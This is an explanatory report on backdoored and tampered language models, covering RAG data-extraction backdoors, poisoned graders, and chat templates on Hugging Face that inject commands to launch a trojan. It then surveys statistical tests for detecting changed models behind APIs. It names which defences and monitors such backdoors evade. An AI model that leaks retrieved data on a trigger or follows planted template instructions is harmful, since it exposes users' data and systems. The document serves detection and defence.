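Two studies put a backdoored model into a RAG system whose search and documents were clean. The earlier one, *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), poisoned 5% of the data used to fine-tune three open models on medical questions. The poisoned examples taught the models to copy out their reference passages whenever a question contained a trigger word.

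The systems retrieved three documents per question from a collection that included 23.9 million medical articles. With the trigger, the models revealed at least one of the three documents in 81.6% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 94.1% for Gemma 2B and 96.7% for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over four sets of questions. Llama's rate was above 98% on three sets but only 30.6% on the fourth. An accuracy test would not have raised suspicion. On one set, the backdoored Llama model answered 54.4% of ordinary questions correctly, against 52.8% for the model trained on clean data.

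Peng and colleagues also tried two defences on Gemma. A system prompt that told the model not to repeat its context only lowered the success rate from 97.0% to 94.6%. A filter that blocked answers sharing more than 95% of their entities, such as names and dates, with the passages stopped all copied leaks. When they trained the model to paraphrase instead, the filter only lowered the rate from 65.4% to 43.0%.

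The backdoor also made the model more likely to repeat its context in response to ordinary requests without the trigger. In one test, such requests worked 16% to 19% of the time on the backdoored Gemma model, compared with at most 1% on the original and below 1% on Gemma fine-tuned on clean data. Someone with a reference copy could therefore check for the backdoor without knowing the trigger, by sending both models such requests and comparing how often each one repeats its context. This might not work for a more carefully trained backdoor.

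In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to output the passages in a disguised form that the attacker can decode. They poisoned 40% of the fine-tuning data, which is realistic for an attacker who publishes the finished model. They tested three models of about 3 billion parameters on medical dialogues, company emails and source code, with 2,000 test cases for each. The table shows the range of success rates across models and datasets for their method and the two methods of Peng and colleagues.

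| Check on the system | Copied | Paraphrased | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63–100% | 10–77% | 58–100% |
| Similarity to the passages | 0% | 0% | 58–100% |
| SelfDefend, designed to detect jailbreaks | 63–97% | 10–74% | 57–98% |
| CanaryRAG, designed to detect extraction from RAG systems | 0–12% | 0–23% | 57–99% |

No check lowered the success rate of the disguised leaks by more than ten percentage points in any setting. Further fine-tuning on clean data didn't remove the backdoor either. The success rate stayed between 89% and 100% on the medical dialogues and between 54% and 86% on the other two datasets. Scores for ordinary answers differed from those of clean models by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

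The backdoor accounts for only about half of the measured extraction success on source code. An extraction counted as successful if its overlap with the retrieved text exceeded a threshold, and clean models passed that threshold in 40% to 44% of cases by writing similar code. The backdoor raised the rate to 86% to 88%. The study tested only one disguise and three detectors. Disguised text doesn't read like a normal answer, so a check for ordinary prose in the expected language might catch it.

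Access control would help against all three kinds of leak. In both studies, the attacker has to send questions through the application and can get only what the search returns. If the search returns only documents that the person asking is allowed to read, a leak reveals nothing that person couldn't already see. The retailer could apply this rule in its document store, whatever model it uses.

### Thirty days or sixty

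Suppose the assistant wrongly told an employee that a kettle bought 40 days ago qualifies for a full refund because the limit is 60 days. The developer wants to know whether the cause was a poisoned document, a retrieval fault, an ordinary model error or a changed model.

The developer should check the stored passages first. If the policy paragraph in the trace allows full refunds until day 60, the developer should compare it with the official policy, since someone may have altered the document. If the trace contains the warranty terms or last year's policy instead, the search is at fault. The developer should read every passage, because a hidden instruction could be in a different document from the refund rule.

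If the passages are correct, the developer can replay the stored messages, for example 100 times on the live server and 100 times on a reference copy with the same settings. Repetition matters because sampling is random. A model that makes this mistake 5% of the time has a 64% chance of making it at least once in 20 attempts, so one extra wrong answer is weak evidence of tampering. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the need for repetition, because according to OpenTelemetry the same seed only makes the same result more likely. The stored messages also have to match the originals exactly. OpenTelemetry lets tools filter or shorten them, and either change could remove the trigger.

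| Wrong answers on the live server | Wrong answers on the reference copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 | 3 of 100 | An ordinary error that the model makes now and then |
| 96 of 100 | 95 of 100 | Misleading messages, a consistent weakness of the model, or a backdoor in both copies |
| 96 of 100 | 3 of 100 | The live server differs from the reference copy |
| 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | A rare error, or a cause that has since disappeared |

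In the last case the true error rate is probably below 3%, but an attacker or operator may have restored the original model in the meantime. Smaller gaps, such as 12 wrong answers against 7, could be due to chance.

If the two servers clearly differ, the developer can find the responsible part by swapping one component at a time. Anyone with the files can test the template and the weights in all four combinations:

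| | Live weights | Reference weights |
|---|---|---|
| Live template | 96 of 100 wrong | 95 of 100 wrong |
| Reference template | 4 of 100 wrong | 3 of 100 wrong |

The template is responsible here, because the errors occur with either set of weights. Changed weights would instead produce errors throughout the left column. If only the top left combination failed, the attack would need both the template and the weights, for instance because the template adds a phrase that triggers a backdoor in the weights. Fogel and colleagues note that servers automatically load the template packaged in a GGUF file. To test the reference template with the live file, the developer therefore has to override the packaged template explicitly, or the server will use that one instead. The developer can also swap adapters, sampling settings and server software in the same way, and can test for interference by a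 relay by sending a request directly to the server.

Swapping the documents helps the developer distinguish a poisoned passage from a harmless one that happens to contain a trigger. A hidden instruction in a poisoned passage should cause errors in the reference copy too, unless the live model is unusually likely to follow instructions. A trigger affects only the changed model. To test for one, the developer can reword the policy paragraph without changing its meaning and replay it on both servers. If the live server's errors disappear while the reference copy answers correctly throughout, the original wording was probably the trigger.

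If the model is open, a customer with only API access can still compare the live service with a reference copy. For a closed model sold through a reseller, the customer can use the developer's official API as the reference. If every copy may contain the backdoor, the customer can replay the messages on an unrelated model, which at least shows whether the messages are clear enough to answer correctly.

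### When the same model writes the queries or grades the answers

In many RAG applications the model also turns the question into a search query, so a changed model can influence which documents are retrieved. If it searches for "warranty returns 60 days", the search may return the warranty terms, and the model can answer faithfully from the wrong document. The answer would pass a groundedness check, and the trace would look like a retrieval fault. To detect the change, the developer has to replay the query-writing step separately and compare the live model's queries with the reference model's.

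Queries sent to an outside search service can also carry information out of the organisation. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) examines backdoored agents that leak data through their tools. An output filter would miss such a leak because it would not appear in the answer, so the retailer would have to filter the queries too.

Using the same model to grade answers is riskier still. A grading request normally contains the question, the passages and the answer, so it also contains any trigger in the question or passages. A template like that of Fogel and colleagues would add its instruction to the grading request as well, and a model instructed to give wrong but plausible answers might approve the false refund limit. An unconditional change would affect every grading request of the same form. The grader would then miss the answers it was supposed to catch, and detection rates measured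 with intact judges would no longer apply.

An attacker can also target the grader. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who controls both the model that answers and the model that grades. Poisoning 1% of the grader's training data tripled the score of the attacker's model. With 10% poisoned, graders meant to filter toxic prompts classified them as harmless 89% of the time. Graders that rank documents for a RAG system put the poisoned document first 97% of the time. In the refund assistant, such a grader could place a false policy at the top of the results, with a high relevance score in the trace.

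Tong and colleagues reduced the attack's success to nearly zero by merging the poisoned grader's weights with those of other models. Merging requires access to compatible weights, and it wouldn't remove an instruction from a chat template. A simpler precaution is to grade answers with a model from a different developer on a different server. The separate server matters because an attacker who can rewrite one model's template on an Ollama server can probably rewrite a second model's template there too.

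## Statistical tests for a changed model behind an API

The replays of the kettle question began with a known wrong answer, but a developer can also check for a changed model before anyone notices one, by regularly sending prompts to the API and comparing the answers with those from a reference.

Because sampling is random, the developer has to compare distributions of answers. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the reference gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the live API gives that answer. A statistical test assumes that *P* = *Q* and raises an alarm if the observed answers would be very unlikely under that assumption. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when *P* = *Q*, and its power is the probability of an alarm when they differ.

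The reference for a test can be a trusted copy of the model, the developer's official API, or the same API at an earlier date. Earlier answers are the easiest to get, but comparing against them can reveal only changes made after they were collected.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that needs only the text of the answers. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, then computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

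MMD = *A<sub>PP</sub>* + *A<sub>QQ</sub>* − 2*A<sub>PQ</sub>*

*A<sub>PP</sub>* is the average number of matching positions between two reference answers, *A<sub>QQ</sub>* the average between two live answers, and *A<sub>PQ</sub>* the average between a reference answer and a live answer. If the models are the same, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose the averages are 12 for two reference answers, 14 for two live answers, and 9 for one of each. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8, and the tester checks how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

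In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tried the test on smaller models with 8-bit weights and found a power below 20%, usually close to the 5% that false alarms alone would produce.

The experiment most relevant to backdoors involves fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on code, then tested it with requests to continue Wikipedia passages. The test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, although the prompts were unrelated to the training data. An attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a model would probably also struggle to confine the effect to the trigger.

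Gao and colleagues also audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

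Zhang and colleagues later applied the same test to three of the shadow APIs they studied. At one reseller, answers from the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models' answers on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing the test doesn't certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the prompts it samples.

### Ranking each answer

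A dishonest provider could recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to be harder to spot, which uses ordinary user prompts and sends each one only once. The tester needs a local copy of the genuine model and access to its scores.

For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the API and 100 from the local copy. Each answer is scored on how unexpected its tokens are. The local copy ranks all possible next tokens at every position from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. The tester then calculates *r*, the share of local answers that score lower than the API's answer, with ties broken at random.

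If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the values of *r* for different prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*<sub>(*i*)</sub>)²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the *i*-th smallest value. Four values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 and give a statistic of 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, because the API's answers are nearly always more unexpected than the local ones. A real test uses 100 prompts.

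Zhu and colleagues measured their test's statistical power while varying the share of requests that went to the changed model from 0% to 100%. For hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, the test's average power was 0.86 to 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for model equality testing. Of the experiments in these studies, this one is the closest to testing a template that adds an instruction to every request. But jailbreak prompts change a model's overall manner. A planted sentence about refunds might hardly affect answers on other subjects, so a tester would have to ask about refunds.

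The test also detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass. It was weaker at detecting 4-bit quantization, with averages of 0.39 to 0.64, and nearly useless for 8-bit quantization, at 0.05 to 0.13.

### Tracking log probabilities

Log probabilities show how close the alternatives were to the token the model chose, which the answer alone doesn't show, so a test that uses them needs far fewer tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, 23% returned log probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens.

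Identical requests don't return identical log probabilities, so the test compares averages. The tester sends the prompt *N* times in each of two periods. Let *u<sub>ji</sub>* be the log probability of token *i* in request *j* of the earlier period, and *v<sub>ji</sub>* the same for the later one. If a token is missing from a response, the tester uses the lowest log probability in that response instead. The averages are

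*a<sub>i</sub>* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *u<sub>ji</sub>*

*b<sub>i</sub>* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *v<sub>ji</sub>*

and the test statistic is the average gap between them over all *n* tokens that appeared:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*a<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*|

Suppose three tokens appeared, with averages of −0.50, −1.60 and −2.40 before and −0.58, −1.45 and −2.43 after. The gaps are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.03, so their mean, *S*, is about 0.087.

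A permutation test then shows whether that is more than noise. With *N* = 10, the tester pools all 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and computes *S* again. If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and a random split should often give a value as large as the real one. The *p*-value is the share of splits that do:

*p* = (number of splits with *S* at least as large as observed) / (number of splits)

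If only 4 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.087, *p* is 0.004, and the tester concludes that the distribution has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues compared this method with model equality testing and with a set of 100 algebra questions, on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The alterations were ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning, removed weights and random noise. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, where guessing would score 0.5.

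| | Log-probability tracking | Algebra questions | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.670 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.864–0.958 | 0.802–0.944 | 0.612–0.731 |
| Yearly cost of hourly sampling | $0.14 | $332 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the two best methods overlap, so the saving in cost is clearer than the gain in accuracy. The $0.14 a year, calculated at GPT-4.1 prices, pays for one request an hour, so a test with *N* = 10 needs ten hours of new data. Running the full test every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

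LoRA fine-tuning was hard for all three methods to detect because it changed the weights so little. After one training step on a small Qwen model, the LoRA version was about 3,000 times closer to the original than the ordinarily fine-tuned one. After 256 steps it was still 250 times closer. This matters because an attacker can also use LoRA to plant a backdoor with little compute. But Chauvin and colleagues deliberately used a very low learning rate, a hundredth of the one Zhu and colleagues used. A LoRA backdoor strong enough to work reliably may well change the weights more than most of the versions in this comparison did. The experiment didn't test this, because none of the altered models contained a backdoor.

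### Changes on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared successive windows of 24 responses and, instead of using the permutation test, reported a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

Monitoring detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rates varied a lot between providers. Fireworks had nine changes on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable.

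Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, but nobody outside the providers knows what happened. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a harmless change to the tokenizer.

Providers can also make this kind of monitoring more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter.

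### Prompts with two equally likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) introduces B3IT, a method for the many APIs that don't return log probabilities. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, and a small change in the weights won't alter it. If two tokens are tied for most likely, small numerical differences between requests decide which one comes out, so repeated requests return both. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and then only one appears.

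The method has two stages:

1. The tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. Sampling these prompts 50 more times gives the reference distribution.
2. At each later check, the tester samples the same prompts a few times and compares the results with the reference.

The simplest rule would be to raise an alarm whenever a token appears in one set of samples but not in the other. With two equally likely tokens and three new samples, all three would be the same by chance 25% of the time, so this rule would cause far too many false alarms. Using several prompts helps, because five independent ties would all appear broken by chance in only about one check in 1,000. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues averaged the total variation distance over five prompts:

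TV = ½ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> |*p*(*t*) − *q*(*t*)|

where *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are the shares of token *t* in the reference and in the new samples. If one token appeared in 26 of the 50 reference samples, another in 24, and only the first in the three new samples, the distance is 0.48.

B3IT compares an API's current responses with its earlier ones, so the tester needs neither the weights nor a reference copy of the model. With an hourly check of 15 requests, it achieved an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached an AUC of 0.61 at the same price.

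Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, although the endpoints and criteria were different. One change matched a public announcement. On January 29, 2026, Together AI began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name.

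### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, so a test that compares an API with one exact setup may flag all of them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to detect a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model, while tolerating these differences. Their test uses the API's text output and a local copy of the model.

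The local copy computes how surprising each token of an answer is. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the negative log probability of the token at position *i*, *H<sub>i</sub>* its expected value and *σ<sub>i</sub>*² its variance, the score of the answer is

*z* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*s<sub>i</sub>* − *H<sub>i</sub>*) / √(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *σ<sub>i</sub>*²)

The tester first finds the temperature at which the scores of all the answers sum as close to zero as possible. This removes most shifts that affect every answer, such as those from a higher temperature. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold for this count, the tester simulates audits of the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and uses the highest threshold that any of them requires. In the published tests, the threshold was between five and eight answers out of 200.

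An audit of 200 requests cost at most $0.16 and needed two to eight minutes on one GPU. On 26 ordinary endpoints for two open models, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. On long answers, the test almost never detected this substitute, even when it handled a quarter of the requests.

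Mei and colleagues also adjusted model equality testing and the rank-based test to tolerate the same honest configurations. Both then had zero power to detect 10% substitution in short answers. Other adaptations might do better, but the result shows how much power a test can lose when it has to accept every reasonable setup.

| Test | What the API must return | What the tester compares it with | Reported cost |
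|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | Answers from a trusted copy or an earlier date | Under $1 per audit |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text | A local copy and its scores | 100 API requests and 10,000 local answers |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | Earlier responses | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
| B3IT | Text at zero temperature | Earlier responses | $2.20 a year for one check an hour |
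| API-TAIL | Text | A local copy and its scores | Up to $0.16 and 8 minutes of computing per audit |

### Which kinds of tampering change the answers

| Change | Can ordinary test prompts reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A different model | Usually |
| A backdoor added by ordinary fine-tuning | Usually, even without the trigger |
| A backdoor added by very light LoRA training | Perhaps not |
| A template that adds text to every request | Often, especially if the prompts concern the subject of the added text |
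| A template that changes only system messages | Only if the test includes a system message |
| A template that adds text after a trigger | Only if the test includes the trigger |
| Anything already present in the reference | No |

Backdoors in the weights usually shift a model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts, whereas a template that acts only on a trigger leaves them unchanged. Larger shifts take less data to detect. For the neuron edits of Zeng and colleagues, an ideal test, given the exact original and altered probabilities, would need roughly 2,500 tokens to detect the smallest average shift (a KL divergence of 0.0022) and 300 to detect the largest (0.0180), with 5% false alarms and 5% misses. Real tests need more tokens because the altered probabilities aren't known in advance.

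The NemoClaw attack added its text to every system message. A probe containing only the letter "x" has no system message, so the attack could leave its prompt unchanged and the test would miss it. Developers should send test prompts in the same form as real requests, with the application's own system message and any tool descriptions. The added text shouldn't weaken the test, since longer prompts were slightly better at detecting changes in the experiments on log-probability tracking. A system message of 50 tokens would raise the yearly cost of hourly requests from $0.14 to about $1.45.

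Some substitution tests are designed to ignore the kind of change that a tampered template makes. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge and is designed to give the same result whatever the system prompt. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main test and wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine endpoints. With so few genuine endpoints, that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 17%. A test like this would be good for checking whether a reseller has replaced GPT-6, but it would probably miss a planted instruction about refunds, because the underlying model would still have the same knowledge.

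API-TAIL falls in between. One endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Another such endpoint also used 4-bit weights and ignored the temperature setting, and API-TAIL flagged it in 0.4% of audits with short answers and 53% with long ones.

### How many prompts it takes to hit a trigger

If a share *q* of normal requests contains the trigger, the probability that *n* independent requests include it at least once is

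1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To have a 95% chance of including it, the tester needs about 3/*q* requests.

| Requests that contain the trigger | Chance that 500 requests include it | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 3,000,000 |

A test's chance of including a trigger depends on how many different prompts it uses. Model equality testing collects 250 answers from just 25 prompts, so if a trigger is found in 1 of 10,000 requests, the test has a 0.25% chance of including it. The chance is 1% for the rank-based test, which uses 100 prompts, and 2% for API-TAIL, which uses 200. Log-probability tracking repeats one prompt, so a year of hourly requests covers no more triggers than the first request.

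The calculation is also valid only if the test prompts resemble real traffic. Prompts from Wikipedia or a public collection of chats may never mention a kettle. The retailer would do better to take test prompts from its own logs and include the retrieved passages, since a passage can contain the trigger.

Even then, a test that includes the trigger once can miss the backdoor. One strange answer among 30,000 won't noticeably change the overall distribution, and API-TAIL raises an alarm only if at least six of 200 answers are atypical. The developer would have to examine unusual answers individually. If 1% of the answers to prompts without the trigger also look unusual, the developer would have to check about 300 answers to find the one the trigger caused. The developer could rerun the prompt for each one several times on the live server and the reference copy, as with the kettle question.

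### False alarms

The values a model computes can change slightly even when nobody has touched its files. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect rounding. Successive requests may also run on different types of graphics processor. In August 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and saw the log probabilities fluctuate around stable averages. A test that required identical values would have raised an alarm almost immediately.

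These effects usually matter less for tests based on text. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of processor, their test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials, slightly above the intended 5%. Formatting caused a much bigger problem. Model equality testing flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model in every trial because the API left out the space at the beginning of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. Tests that compare text position by position need such differences removed first.

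*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a provider's new system prompt or sampling setting can shift the same model's answers enough for a test to report a substitution. The effect depends on the size of the change. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a small temperature change in 8% of cases and a different base model in 78%, but it also flagged the genuine model in 60% of cases when the temperature was zero. Before API-TAIL's honest configurations included repetition penalties, it wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint, which apparently applies such a penalty, in 27% of audits.

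Running a test more often produces more false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 a year on an unchanged endpoint, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold or a rule that a change must last several days before it triggers an alarm. Either approach delays the alarm or hides smaller changes.

### What caused the change

A test can correctly detect a change without identifying what changed or who changed it. The same shift in the answers could come from a backdoor, a cheaper model, a new safety rule or an announced update. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) describes a harmless example. In October 2026, OpenAI updated the GPT-6 Luna model in ChatGPT under the same name to make its answers shorter and less flattering. On a set of health questions, the average answer shrank by 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters.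 Comparing answers from before and after the update would probably reveal the change, and someone who hadn't read the release notes might suspect tampering.

Someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of xAI's Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, according to a company statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The new prompt instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics and another, reported by SpaceDaily, about how often HBO had changed its name.

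xAI said that the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on X received a modified prompt. xAI blamed two on employees and one on a faulty update.

People could notice the May change to Grok's prompt without a statistical test because the answers were obviously off topic. An instruction to recommend one company's products only when users asked for advice would have been much harder to spot. A test of xAI's API might have missed even the May change, since the altered prompt belonged to the bot on X. IT-Online reports that xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can now review them, but publishing them doesn't prove that the running bot uses the same version.

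Anthropic's problems in the same year came from bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that made Claude's answers worse in August and September:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from August 5, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31.
- A faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
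- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

At the initial rate of 0.8%, an audit of 200 requests would have contained one or two affected answers on average, too few for any of the text-based tests to detect. The routing was also "sticky", so if one of a customer's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Nearly all of a tester's requests might therefore have been affected, or none. This breaks the assumption that samples are independent, so it would be better to test from several accounts and locations. Log-probability tracking wasn't possible, because Anthropic's API didn't return log probabilities when *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* surveyed providers in March 2025.

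Anthropic had far better access and still took weeks to find the bugs. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

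A similar case followed in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt limiting the length of answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the new line, but a broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop. If that meant a fall from 70% to 67% correct, a simple comparison would need about 3,800 questions per version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

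All three changes were in the software around the model, and Anthropic says its API was unaffected. A customer running any of these tests on the API would have missed what users of the coding tool had correctly noticed. To cover both, a developer has to run the same probes through the finished application and directly against the API. If only the application's answers shift, the developer can start by checking the application's prompts and settings.

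## Checking the model file: templates, hashes and signatures

Statistical tests of an API can show that a model has changed, but not what changed. Someone with the model file can often find out, because the chat template is readable text and a program can compare two copies of it exactly. This check has to apply to one particular version of the file, as an attack in November 2026 shows.

### Two templates that changed after upload

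*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes five malicious models that the security project Malspark found on Hugging Face. Two came from an account called Mir2k, which uploaded them on November 22 and 24 and advertised them as free of the usual refusals. Each file had a clean chat template but contained a Windows trojan after the weights, in a region that model servers never read.

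On November 26 the account replaced both templates with new ones containing an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If a user pasted that command into a Windows terminal, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the account rewrote the templates twice that day, about nine hours apart.

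A developer who read either template on November 25 would have found nothing wrong. If their server fetched the latest version two days later, it would have run a template they had never seen, under the same model name.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid and were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. If the latest message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had tested this design in the laboratory. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

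The five models had 2,428 downloads by November 27. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the number of infected computers is unknown and that downloads are not people, though Düzgün's title describes them as victims. Loading a file did not by itself start the trojan; a user had to run the command or, with the timdedid models, an agent had to follow the instruction and have permission to carry it out.

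### Pinning the revision and the digest

On Hugging Face, a model's name refers to a repository that its owner can change at any time. Each change creates a commit, whose identifier specifies the exact version of every file in the repository. Developers can pin a model by loading a particular commit instead of the latest. They should also compute the model file's SHA-256 digest and store it with the commit identifier, because the digest still identifies the file if someone renames it or copies it to another platform.

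KIberblick used a digest to identify a copy of a malicious file without downloading it. It fetched the manifest of another timdedid model from Ollama's public library. The manifest lists the digests of the model's parts, and one matched that of a malicious file in Malspark's report. The model was still available on November 29, with 173 downloads.

Digests work less well for blocking known threats than for pinning a trusted file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes a campaign that uploaded a new build of its malicious app to Hugging Face roughly every 15 minutes. Each build had a new digest, so a blocklist was always out of date. A pin avoids this problem because it accepts only one file.

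But a pin also preserves anything malicious in the file. A developer who pinned a Mir2k model on November 27 without reading its template would have kept the malicious template, and one who pinned it on November 25 would have kept the trojan, though not the template that led users to start it. The developer therefore has to examine each version before approving it.

It helps to record separate digests for the template and the weights as well as one for the whole file. If only the template's digest changes between two versions, the developer knows where to look. Neither of these two digests would have revealed the trojan, however, because it was in neither part. To find data of that kind, a program can calculate where the file ought to end. The header gives the position and size of each tensor (a block of weights), so the expected length is

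*L* = *d* + max<sub>*i*</sub>(*o<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>i</sub>*)

where *d* is the start of the data section, *o<sub>i</sub>* is the position of tensor *i* within that section and *s<sub>i</sub>* is its size. Suppose the data section starts at 6 MB and the last tensor ends 5,000 MB later. The file should be 5,006 MB long, apart from a little padding. Mir2k's trojan would have added another 11.47 MB.

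Düzgün notes that the loader for Safetensors, another common format, rejects files with unexplained data at the end, whereas llama.cpp and LM Studio ignore such data. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, checks for this data and can rebuild the file without it. The rebuilt file has the same weights but a new digest, so it won't match any digest the publisher released.

### Comparing the template with the publisher's

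The developer then extracts the template from the file, which takes little computing because GGUF stores it near the beginning, ahead of the weights. For *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson read only about the first 20 MB of each file. Some files contain several templates, such as a separate one for requests that offer the model tools. The developer has to compare all of them, since the server may use a different one for each kind of request.

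Hugging Face also publishes templates online. Its data on ggml-org's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-GGUF*, for example, includes the full text of the file's template. This is convenient for a first look, but Pillar Security, where Fogel works, warned that an attacker can set up a repository to display a clean template while the file people download contains a different one. The developer should therefore extract the template from the file that the server will load.

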